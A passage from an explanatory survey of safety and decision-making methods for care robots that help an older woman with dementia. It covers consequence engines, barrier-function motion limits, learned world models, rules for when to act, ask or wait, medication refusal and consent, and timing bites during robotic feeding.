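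Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the approach to humanoid robots. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that the indecision persisted in later trials with two stand-ins in danger. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. The engine re-evaluates its options about once a second, so a slight change in the scores can reverse the choice, and Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". A rule that makes the robot finish what it has begun would stop the switching, but it would not settle who should come first. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left that open because they considered it an ethical decision rather than an engineering one. In a care home, two residents may stand up at the same moment, so somebody has to make that decision before the robot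 arrives.

### What formal verification showed

Trials cover only the situations that someone sets up. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rewrote the engine so that a model checker could examine it. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program. They shrank the arena to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

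Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that human. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the second human did 71.8% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which could leave the hole between it and that human.

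They then checked the engine without any arena. They gave it four abstract actions and tested each with every possible combination of four outcomes, such as the human falling in or the robot colliding with something. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the others. So the engine chooses the least bad option, given its predictions. The proof holds even when those predictions are wrong. If the simulator places the resident's hand on the wall when she has already let go, the engine will choose the best action for a resident who is still holding on.

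Dennis and colleagues also point out that the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless action leads to a position where every remaining action is harmful. For example, it may score driving into a dead-end hallway ahead of the resident as safe, even though the robot can only get out by passing her once she has followed.

### Limits on every movement

A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in the half second between two rounds of simulation, so it also needs a faster check on each command sent to its motors. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents E2-CARE, which provides such a check for physically assistive robots.

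E2-CARE starts from a scene graph, a map that stores things and their relations instead of raw images. Each object, person and room is an entry, and links record facts such as "the cup is on the table". The robot's base, arm and gripper are also entries, as is any tool it is holding. Including them matters because danger often comes from a combination, such as a person standing near a gripper that holds a knife with the blade pointing towards them.

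The software derives two kinds of rule from the graph. Hard constraints, which the designers write in advance, are rules the robot must never break, such as a minimum distance from people. Soft constraints are preferences the robot follows when it can, and a language model writes them for each situation. For example, if someone is watching television while the robot feeds them, the arm should stay out of their line of sight and move slowly.

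A control barrier function turns such a rule into a limit on motion. For a minimum distance, the function h is the amount of room left:

h = distance to person − minimum distance

The robot is within the rule as long as h is not negative. To keep it there, the software requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The number α determines how quickly the robot may use up the remaining room. If the person is standing still, h shrinks as fast as the robot approaches, so the approach speed may be at most α × h. Wu and colleagues use a minimum distance of 0.10 metres in an example with a knife. With that minimum and an assumed α of 2 per second, h is 0.20 at a distance of 0.30 metres, and the robot may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. At 0.15 metres, h is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 metres per second. At 0.10 metres, the limit is zero. The robot therefore slows smoothly instead of braking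 at the last moment. A larger α would let it approach faster and slow down later.

If the robot's planned movement would break several constraints at once, the software looks for the closest command that satisfies all the hard ones. It may break soft constraints, but the penalty rises with the square of each violation, so it chooses several small violations over one large one.

The guarantee doesn't account for the resident's own movement, which matters if she has poor balance. In the formula as Wu and colleagues apply it, only the robot's joint movements change h. Suppose she sways towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second when they are 0.15 metres apart. The formula still lets the robot approach at 0.1 metres per second, although it would have to back away at 0.2 to keep the distance from shrinking too fast. A detector updates her position about every four milliseconds, so the limit tightens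 as she gets closer, but the formula doesn't force the robot to retreat until she is already inside the minimum distance. Adding her measured speed to the formula would make the robot retreat earlier.

The robot's distance estimate also has to be accurate. If the camera overestimates her distance by eight centimetres, a ten-centimetre margin shrinks to two. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the controller is safe only to the extent that the robot's perception is accurate.

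The researchers tested E2-CARE in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. Three people labelled the constraints each situation called for, and the software found between 89% and 95% of them, depending on the task. The next test measured how much of the time the robot kept to all its constraints, hard and soft.

| Task | Situation | E2-CARE | Same skills without constraints |
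|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Watching television | 96% | 35% |
| Feeding | Dining with others | 90% | 36% |
| Preparing food | Person nearby | 92% | 46% |
| Preparing food | Caregiver present | 83% | 31% |
| Combing hair | Watching television | 87% | 38% |
| Combing hair | Talking to caregiver | 85% | 33% |
| Bathing | Chair in bathtub | 75% | 34% |
| Bathing | In bed | 66% | 42% |

The constraints help in every task, but least in bed bathing, where the robot is in contact with a largely undressed person. Better cameras would not solve this, because the figure for bed bathing rose only to 74% even with perfect information about the scene. A lapse may be as minor as blocking the view of a screen, so these figures do not measure injuries. The robot's build also matters, as two arms with a more restricted range of movement kept to their constraints only about 55% of the time.

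The user study had only five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. They ate with the help of one of two robot arms, or prepared food beside one that held a knife, then rated the robot's safety, the appropriateness of its behaviour and their own satisfaction. In the dining scenarios, E2-CARE scored higher on all three than the same robot without constraints, with the largest gain in appropriateness. For safety reasons, nobody worked beside an unconstrained robot with a knife, so the high ratings in that scenario have no comparison. Participants in their twenties can also step away from an arm that comes too close, which the resident may be unable to do.

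### World models learned from data

Both methods so far need a designer to describe the world in advance. That works for walls and distances but is much harder for a sleeve, a blanket or a full cup of tea. A learned world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, from what the robot has observed and a proposed action. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) explains that these models can approximate the behaviour of cloth and liquids directly from data, something hand-built physics simulators struggle to do.

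*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model much like a consequence engine. The robot's control software proposes a movement about a second long, the video model generates a rough picture of the outcome, and a small separate network, Safe-Guard, estimates the risk. If the risk is low, the robot carries on. Otherwise, it backs off and tries again. The researchers trained Safe-Guard on about 25,000 labelled examples, many of which they made by deliberately spoiling good movements, for instance by loosening the grip so that an object slipped.

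In simulation, the check cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without making the robot worse at its tasks. On a real robot arm, it cut staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. It raised three false alarms in another 60 runs that had no obstacles.

Safe-Guard's learned prediction prevented more drops than a conventional collision check across 400 simulated trials. The collision check knew the exact shape and position of everything, and it reduced the trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11. But it only reduced dropped objects from 56 to 49, because geometry alone rarely predicts that a cup will slip. Safe-Guard reduced them to 25.

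General-purpose models did not predict hazards well by default. Shan and colleagues asked ten of them 300 questions about whether a given movement would end in a hazard. They scored each model by averaging the share of hazards it caught and the share of safe movements it recognized as safe. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5%, and Safe-Guard scored 94.2%. The general-purpose models had no generated picture of the outcome. With better inputs and some examples, the best of them reached 81%.

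These tests all took place on tabletops. Safe-Guard reduced hazards less on four tasks it had not trained on, from 29.8% to 17.3% of trials. It also predicts only about a second ahead, so it would not detect that a robot parked in the hallway will be in the resident's way when she gets there. Backing off is also a poor default in care, because if she is holding the robot's arm to steady herself, a retreat could pull her over.

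Developers can also use a world model to test a robot before it enters anyone's home. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and had a video model generate what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand on the way. The researchers rebuilt the scene with props, so that no one's hand was at risk, and the real robot did the same.

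Across more than 1,600 real trials, Choromanski and colleagues' video model also ranked eight versions of the control software accurately, although it underestimated how often they succeeded. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between scores from a video model and scores from real tests. These results support using a world model to choose the better of two versions, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular movement next to a particular person will be safe. Choromanski and colleagues' videos lasted eight seconds and did not depict contact reliably, and in one case an object appeared out of nowhere.

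*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that when a robot plans with such a model, errors build up over a long prediction, and planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If all 30 actions on a robot's list are equally risky and the model mistakenly rates one of them as safe, the robot will choose that one. A longer list of actions makes such a mistake more likely.

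As a safeguard, a robot can compare its prediction with what then happens. In examples from *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), a gap between the two often coincided with a real error, such as a failed grasp. The robot could stop when the gap grows, but by then it has already begun to move.

### Predicting contact force

A robot that washes or dresses someone cannot keep its distance, so it has to predict how hard it will press. E2-CARE measures the force instead of predicting it. During contact, it switches to a controller that yields to the force it senses, and it stops if that force exceeds a set limit.

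A simulator can predict force only if it treats the body as soft. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) sets seven small tasks, such as touching a forearm or scrubbing an abdomen, and compares the peak force with the level at which pain begins. That level is 100 newtons (about the weight of ten kilograms) for the muscles of the forearm and upper arm, and 60 newtons for the abdomen. Fragile skin may well bruise or tear at forces below these pain limits. The benchmark's measures have not been clinically validated as care scores.

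Clothing adds a layer between the robot and the body. *Wearing A Coat* (2026) simulates dressing by first calculating the force needed for the fabric to stick wherever it touches the body, then correcting the result to obey the laws of friction. Whether the fabric sticks or slides matters to the wearer, because a sleeve that sticks pulls the arm along instead of moving up it.

Predictions of gentle contact are hard to check against real measurements. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) used sensors to record the pressure clinicians applied as they demonstrated washing. Their light strokes often fell below the 0.04 newtons that the sensors could detect, so the recordings of those strokes could not be told apart from noise. Holding the body steady took far more force than wiping it. The people being washed also moved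 a great deal, partly by choice and partly because the washing pushed them, so a simulator with a motionless patient would get the force wrong even if it modelled skin perfectly.

A robot's touch can be unwelcome long before it hurts. *PrioriTouch* (2025) asked 98 people how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body, and used the answers to set starting limits. When the robot exceeds a limit, it uses the user's feedback to change which parts of the body it protects first, and works out the new priorities in a simulated copy of the scene before it continues. The simulation can calculate how hard the arm will press on a shoulder, but only the user can tell the robot how much pressure is too much. Eight people, none with visible mobility limitations, tried the system in a bed-bathing task.

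### Will she be startled, comply or refuse?

In the hallway, speaking to the resident may be riskier than driving past her. If the robot reminds her about her tablets while she is walking, she may carry on, turn round, stop or tell it to be quiet. No equation can predict her response the way mechanics predicts the path of a falling cup. Similarly, Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that a consequence engine's simulations work for collisions but cannot establish whether an action threatens someone's free will or their privacy within a family.

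A robot could instead use her past reactions to estimate how likely it is to startle her. Suppose it has spoken to her six times while she was walking and has never startled her. This is weak evidence that speaking is safe, because six calm reactions in a row would still happen about one time in twenty if 39% of such remarks startled her (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To narrow the estimate, the robot would have to keep speaking to her while she walks, which risks startling an unsteady woman. Records from other people avoid that risk, but she may react differently. Her reactions also change with her hearing, her mood and how often the robot has already interrupted her that day.

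Another approach scores social effects directly. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that rates each option on features such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, then chooses by a principle learned from ethicists' judgements. In one simulated test, it decided when a robot should remind a patient about medication and when to notify an overseer. The method helps weigh annoyance against a missed dose, but someone still has to supply an estimate of the annoyance.

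The robot can sometimes ask whether a person is aware of a danger. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot in a smoker's home might check that the owner knows the risks and then leave the matter alone. In some of the experiments that Winfield describes, the robot called out "danger!" to the stand-in. If the stand-in replied that it had understood, the robot stopped treating it as unaware of the danger and did not intervene. But the resident may say "yes, dear" out of politeness and keep walking, and the robot would then not intervene, even though her answer did not show that she had understood.

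### When people react to the robot

The engines described so far mostly treat a person as something that moves through the room without paying attention to the robot. This worked well in a test reported by Winfield. A robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five others that moved about and avoided obstacles but made no predictions. It took a slightly longer route but always kept its safety distance from them.

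The result changed when two robots with the same engine approached each other. Each assumed that the other would continue straight ahead. In four of five runs one turned first and they passed without trouble, but in the fifth both turned at the same moment, into each other's path. Each robot's prediction was wrong because the other was also acting on a prediction. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, compare what followed to the short dance of two pedestrians trying to pass each other. The dance is harmless for two small robots, but the resident loses some of her balance with each sidestep.

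The robot could also simulate her response to each of its actions. It could do this by running its own decision-making software from her position, but that method suits two identical robots, whereas she acts on her own expectations of the robot, which may be wrong. If she believes that it always stops for her, she will walk straight at it even when it isn't going to stop. Winfield expects older people to form such mistaken expectations of care robots and proposes using the same engine to correct them. She could ask "what would you do if I fell down?", and the robot would simulate the fall and describe its response. This is still a thought experiment, and someone with dementia might not remember the answer. If the robot always did the same thing in the hallway, such as stopping at the side without the handrail, she would have less to remember.

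Her reactions also make the robot's predictions hard to check afterwards. If the robot predicts that she will stumble and waits in the kitchen until she has passed, she arrives safely, and the log contains a predicted stumble that never happened. The prediction may have been wrong, or waiting may have prevented the stumble. Software that treats every such entry as a wrong prediction will gradually become less careful and eventually enter the hallway ahead of her.

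## When a robot should act, ask, wait or call for help

The robot has an estimate of what the resident wants and a prediction of what its own movements would do, and either may be wrong. In the hallway it gave the bathroom a probability of 0.57, ahead of the medicine cabinet and the kettle. It could drive ahead and open the bathroom door for her, but if she is going to the kitchen, it would be in her way. It could ask her first, but she is unsteady and would have to stop, listen and answer.

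### Weighing a mistake against a question

One way to decide is to give each outcome a cost and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong guess and A the cost of asking. If a correct act costs nothing and her answer always settles the matter, acting costs (1 − p) × W on average and asking costs A. The robot should therefore act without asking only if

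p > 1 − A / W

This is a form of Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for classification programs that can decline to answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the program answers only when it is more than 80% sure. For the resident, the same estimate of 0.57 leads to different decisions depending on the penalties.

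| Action | Cost if wrong | Cost of asking | Bar | Decision at 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive ahead and open the bathroom door | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | Ask |
| Switch on the bathroom light | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | Act |
| Drive ahead, when questions distress her | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | Ask, narrowly |

In the last row, the expected cost is 4.3 for acting and 4 for asking, so a small change in either figure would reverse the decision. Someone has to choose these numbers by making judgements about her life, because no sensor can supply them.

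The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a program that had this option. It read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, the program did nothing; if it was middling, the program asked; and if it was high, the program opened the calendar. The two thresholds moved with the situation, because an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating and inaction is worse when the user is in a hurry.

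Suppose leaving the resident without help she wanted carries a penalty of 5. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.57 × 5, or 2.85. Asking is still best when the penalty for a question is 1. When questions distress her and the penalty is 4, waiting is better than both asking and acting, although under the simpler rule the robot would ask. Waiting also gives the robot more information, because in a few steps she will either turn in at the bathroom door or walk past it.

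People's answers can also be useless or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that they are correct 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If asking a question carries a penalty of 3 and a wrong repair adds 10, a robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If people always answered correctly, the threshold would be 70%.

For someone with dementia, the effect could be much larger. If the resident's answers were right 50% of the time, useless 20% and wrong 30%, the 0.9 threshold in the table would drop to 0.5, and the robot would drive ahead without asking. The arithmetic is correct, but a robot that follows it is most likely to act without asking around the people least able to correct it. Unreliable answers are a better reason to wait, ask in another way or ask someone else than to go ahead.

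### Questions worth asking

Even a perfect answer to a robot's question is useless if it would not change what the robot does. If the hallway is dark, the resident needs the light on whether she is going to the bathroom, the cabinet or the kettle, so the robot has no reason to ask where she is going. A robot that asks whenever its uncertainty is high enough, as in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), could still ask.

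*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would improve its next action. It generates several things the user might mean, simulates the answer the user would give in each case, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. However, the test used another language model to simulate the users, and simulated users do not get tired or lose track of the conversation.

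When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the software often calculated that asking had no advantage over going ahead. Going ahead without asking suits a robot choosing a television channel, but not one about to move the resident's stick, because she may reach for the stick before she can correct the robot. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a more capable model will not necessarily ask when it should.

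Answering a robot's questions takes effort, which researchers can measure. In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024), 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without them answered questions from a simulated feeding robot while doing other tasks. The first two groups together reported a mean workload of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the third, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers used these reports to build a robot that asks how to pick up a piece of food only when the likely benefit outweighs the predicted workload.

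Nineteen people, including one with multiple sclerosis, then tried the robot. In most trials it asked for help with banana slices, which are soft and hard to skewer, and picked up carrot and cantaloupe unaided. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it added 47% less workload than one that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis found every version undemanding, possibly because they often ask for help in daily life.

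A robot that asks disabled people fewer questions may also fail more often when feeding them. In simulation, Banerjee and colleagues compared a workload model based on the people without limitations with one based on the other two groups. With the second model, the robot asked questions about 33% of foods instead of 87%, and its average success score fell from 0.67 to 0.34.

A single score can hide the trade-off between accuracy and asking fewer questions. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question at every step scores 0.45, while one that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.60. That ranking may be acceptable when the robot is fetching cups, but the score would also favour the less accurate robot when it is fetching medication.

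The timing of questions also matters. *Open-Ended Goal Inference* penalizes an interruption most heavily just after the last question, then steadily lowers the penalty to a minimum. *EgoAsk* (2026) compares questions asked during a household task with questions asked afterwards, on the hypothesis that asking during the task interrupts people more, while asking afterwards forces them to reconstruct what they were doing. The resident may be unable to do that, so a robot that waits until bedtime to ask about the morning's tablets probably won't get a useful answer.

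### Making the probabilities reliable

The act-or-ask rule works only with calibrated probabilities. Calibration means that when the robot gives its best guess a probability of 0.57, the guess is right about 57% of the time. Suppose the software reports 0.95 in situations where it is right only 70% of the time. The robot acts because 0.95 is above the 0.9 threshold, but the expected loss from acting is 3, compared with 1 for asking. The resident's 0.57 has not been checked against outcomes, because it depends on a designer's choice of β. Even a check over 100 comparable evenings would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and her habits may change during those months.

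*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calibrates a language model's judgements about instructions. The software asks the model ten times whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and also collects the model's graded scores for ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A statistical formula, fitted to household instructions with known correct labels, converts these answers and scores into probabilities. The robot then executes the instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

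Derner sets the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20 and for questioning a clear one at 1. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts only when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6. If it may be unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 0.95. The software chose to carry out none of 142 unsafe test instructions. Its average penalty on household instructions was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which was a model with the penalties written into its prompt. In two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, its penalty was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons. All of these tests measured decisions about written instructions, without moving a robot.

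Relying only on the count of the ten votes worked badly with some models. Calibration gives every unanimous vote the same probability, so if that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts on a unanimous vote. With two of the six model set-ups, a vote-only version carried out none of the clear instructions, and a resident would soon give up on a robot that questioned every request for water.

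Conformal prediction produces a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that plan with language models, calling their system KnowNo. The model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. Beforehand, the designers collect examples with known answers, 400 in this case, and record the model's score for the right answer in each. For a target of 85%, they find the score that the right answer reached in about 85% of the examples. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches this score. It acts if only one option is left and asks for help otherwise.

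With a cut-off of 0.25, the resident's robot would keep the bathroom (0.57) and the medicine cabinet (0.28) in the set and drop the kettle (0.16). It would then ask whether she wants the bathroom or her tablets. The method does not need calibrated scores, because a poor model produces a lower cut-off, larger sets and more questions.

Those questions can be frequent. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who had stated only some of their preferences. KnowNo completed 74% of trials, close to its target of 75%, while the same planner without help completed 38%. But KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials, though this was less than a simpler method needed. Across the experiments, it reduced human help by 10% to 24%.

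The guarantee may not hold in care, because it assumes that people answer faithfully and that new situations resemble the calibration examples. It is also an average, so a robot could meet an 85% target by being right 95% of the time by day and 50% at night, if a little over a fifth of its decisions came at night. A 15% error rate might be tolerable for cups but not for medicines. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures have different consequences.

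KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it selects. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned world model, and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the outcomes. The options also include "none of the above". If that is the only option left, the robot asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. When instructions were ambiguous, adding calibration and questions raised success by 15 percentage points. Prompting the vision-language model to reason step by step before scoring the options made matters worse, because it then found ambiguity nearly everywhere and the robot asked almost every time.

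The tests used 40 cases per task, and a researcher was available to steer the arm. There may be nobody to do that in the resident's home, so when the answer is "none of the above", the robot would have to stop and tell someone.

### Better questions and fewer of them

A clarifying question helps only if the robot understands the answer. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025), five people with mild to moderate dementia did word and picture exercises with a robot. Speech recognition failed mostly on answers to follow-up questions, often because people mumbled or spoke quietly. One participant gave seven correct answers out of eleven, but the robot counted six. If a robot mishears a resident's reply about medication, it may act on the wrong answer.

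Offering a few possible answers lets her rely more on recognition and less on memory. *CIRRA* (2026) generates a question with a short list of possible meanings, limited to what the robot can do and the places in the home. "The glasses on the table or the ones by the bed?" is probably easier for her than "Which glasses?" PARAssist's ranked suggestions work similarly. The list should include "neither", or she may choose one of the two to be polite.

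A picture can help confirm what a user wants when a description is vague. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) tested software that asked users how they wanted a desk or table arranged, then showed them an edited photograph of the result for approval. Six participants rated how well the picture matched their intention at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.40 for a Gemini model that asked no questions. The comparison dates from early 2025, and 2.90 is a mediocre score. A picture stays on the screen after a user has forgotten a spoken question, which might help people with dementia, but none of the participants had dementia.

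A robot that learns a person's preferences in advance needs to ask fewer questions later, as long as the learning doesn't exhaust the person. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compared three ways of learning how fast a robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it is doing. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal.

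| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Completed |
| Choosing between pairs of settings | 30 min limit | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | Completed |

Free comments were less tiring than the pairs on every measure. They differed less from the questionnaire, taking two minutes longer but demanding less mental and physical effort. Comments also let people raise things that no questionnaire listed.

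A language model interprets each comment using a framework from occupational therapy, then writes simple yes-or-no rules, such as moving slowly when approaching the user. If someone says the robot scared them by moving too fast, the reason may be weak muscles or a need to feel safe, and the two call for different rules. Three occupational therapists judged that the final rules matched what people had said and posed no practical risk.

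However, the participants had almost no cognitive impairment, and the study didn't include people who can neither speak nor type, who may have the most to gain. A person remotely operated the arm in the videos. The rules also don't change automatically as someone gets used to the robot.

### When a separate monitor takes over

If a resident is lying on the floor, the robot should stop its current task. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) describes a wheeled robot built with a separate system for detecting such emergencies. One language model handles conversation and can choose only from five actions: accompany the resident, go to a known room, fetch something, stop or alert staff. A vision-language model checks the camera images for falls and abnormal postures. When it detects one, it interrupts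 the current task and stops the robot, which then asks about the person's condition and alerts staff.

Residents need the monitor, which doesn't depend on what they say, because the robot can miss a spoken warning before a fall. The robot responded correctly in 84 of 90 spoken trials, compared with 44 for a keyword-based system. "I feel dizzy" produced an alert in nine of ten attempts.

The alert still depends on a network connection, because the monitor passes its finding to a conversation model on remote servers, which then sends the alert. If the connection fails, the robot could stop beside a fallen resident and call nobody. An alarm that goes straight from the monitor to a phone, with a mobile connection as backup, would be safer. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the override in a staged scene but did not report how many falls it caught or missed.

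Under the cost rule, if a missed fall counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless call as 20, the robot should call whenever the probability of a fall exceeds about 2%. Most such calls would be needless, so the robot can first ask the woman whether she is all right. It must call if she doesn't answer, and it should also call if she says "I'm fine" but stays on the floor. Her daughter may be asleep, so the contact list needs a second person and then the emergency services.

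### When the resident says no

At seven the robot reminds the resident about her tablets, and she says she doesn't want them. Her answer is clear, so the robot has to decide how to respond rather than ask what she wants.

The case for accepting her refusal is strong. An adult who understands a treatment may decline it, even unwisely, and a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself remove that right. All five people with dementia who tried the exercise robot had the capacity to consent to the study themselves. The resident may also have a good reason to refuse. The tablets may make her dizzy, which is a risk because she already walks unsteadily. Or she may have taken them already and the robot's record may be wrong, in which case persuading her could cause a double dose. And if the robot reports every refusal to her daughter, she may learn to say yes and then secretly throw the tablets away.

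One reason for the robot to tell a carer is that the woman may have misunderstood. She may believe that it is morning, or that the tablets belong to her late husband. She lives alone, so if the robot says nothing, nobody will know that she has stopped taking them. An alert also leaves the decision open, because a nurse can phone to ask why she stopped and may learn about the dizziness.

These arguments support different limits on different actions. Her refusal can be an absolute limit on what the robot does to her, so it must not hide tablets in her tea or repeat the reminder until she gives in. Whether it tells anyone can depend on the medicine. Missing one cholesterol tablet rarely matters, but missing an epilepsy drug or an anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots, can be dangerous much sooner. Her doctor or pharmacist should sort her medicines by this risk in advance, rather than leaving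 it to a language model. The robot should also tell her before it contacts anyone, because an alert reveals private information and may lead her family to pressure her.

Consent is harder when the resident's capacity fluctuates. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians consider whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The resident may manage this at ten in the morning but not at seven in the evening, and she may be able to choose her supper but not decide whether to stop a heart drug. A form she signed when the robot arrived cannot cover all of these decisions, and she may have forgotten that she agreed to alerts.

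She could instead decide in advance, while she is thinking clearly, what the robot should do if she refuses her tablets when her judgement may be impaired. With her daughter and a nurse, she might agree that the robot will ask once for her reason, offer the tablets again after half an hour, and then tell the nurse only if she still refuses the anticoagulant. The robot would regularly remind her of this agreement and let her change it.

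The woman refusing tonight may have changed her mind for a good reason, so her earlier agreement justifies alerting the nurse much better than it justifies pressuring her. The robot cannot assess her capacity to decide, but it can pass on her words, including any remark that it is morning, and leave the assessment to the nurse. If she also refuses the tablets on mornings when she is lucid, the nurse should ask her doctor to review the prescription.

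## Errors in physical care: feeding, dressing, washing and moving about

When a resident refuses her tablets, the robot can wait half an hour and then tell a nurse, but when it is feeding her, it may have only a second or two to react if she starts to cough. It also moves a fork towards her face dozens of times a day.

### Feeding

For each mouthful, the robot has to pick up the food, judge when the person is ready, find her mouth, hold still while she takes the bite and then withdraw. If it offers food too early, she may take a second mouthful before she has swallowed the first and choke. If she is talking, food can enter her windpipe. Many people with dementia, Parkinson's disease or a stroke have trouble swallowing, and some breathe in food without coughing, which gives the robot nothing to react to. A badly aimed fork can cut a lip or hit an eye, and if the robot withdraws the fork while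 she is still biting, it drags on her teeth. Offering food late does less harm, although a slow meal can tire someone so much that she stops before she has eaten enough.

Feeding robots usually avoid offering bites too early by letting the user trigger each one, with a button or by opening the mouth. All the commercial feeders that Ondras, Anwar and colleagues considered in *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) worked this way. The researchers pointed out that manual triggers are hard for people with cognitive disabilities and awkward in company. Their own system used cameras and microphones on the table to predict when to offer a bite, but it needed two other diners to be present.

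Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, moved the sensors onto the person eating. She wears glasses with a motion sensor on the frame and a microphone against her throat, which picks up chewing, swallowing and her own speech but not the voices around her. Twice a second, the software summarises the last second of these signals in 48 numbers, such as the largest and the average acceleration. A small neural network turns the numbers into ŷ, the predicted time in seconds until the next bite. The robot then follows a simple rule:

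move if ŷ ≤ τ, otherwise stop

The user sets the threshold τ between 4 and 8 seconds, and a higher threshold makes the robot more assertive. If the prediction is 5 seconds, the robot moves for a user who has set τ to 6 and waits for one who has set it to 4.

To train the network, Padmanabha and colleagues recorded 14 people without impairments, strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. A commercial feeding robot called Obi scooped up the food and stopped about 38 centimetres from the mouth. Six participants held down a button to bring the spoon closer. The other eight took part in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. A researcher held down the button for them, watching for the signs that carers use, such as chewing, talking and glances at the robot.

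The predictions were wrong by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds for software that always predicts the average time. With τ at 6, the robot's starts and stops agreed with the participants' own use of the button 67% of the time. A robot that never moved would have agreed about 60% of the time, because participants kept the spoon still for that much of the recording. Padmanabha and colleagues caution that agreement does not measure whether a bite is well timed, since people accept many different timings.

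The robot can still give an acceptable meal because it makes a new prediction every half second, which can cancel a wrong decision to move. At an assumed speed of 10 centimetres per second, the spoon moves five centimetres closer to the mouth in that time, which matters little at arm's length but a great deal just in front of the lips.

Fifteen other people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, then compared WAFFLE with two simpler triggers. They took three bites with each method while eating alone and three more while talking to a researcher.

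| Trigger | Timing judged appropriate, alone | Timing judged appropriate, in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opening the mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| WAFFLE | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

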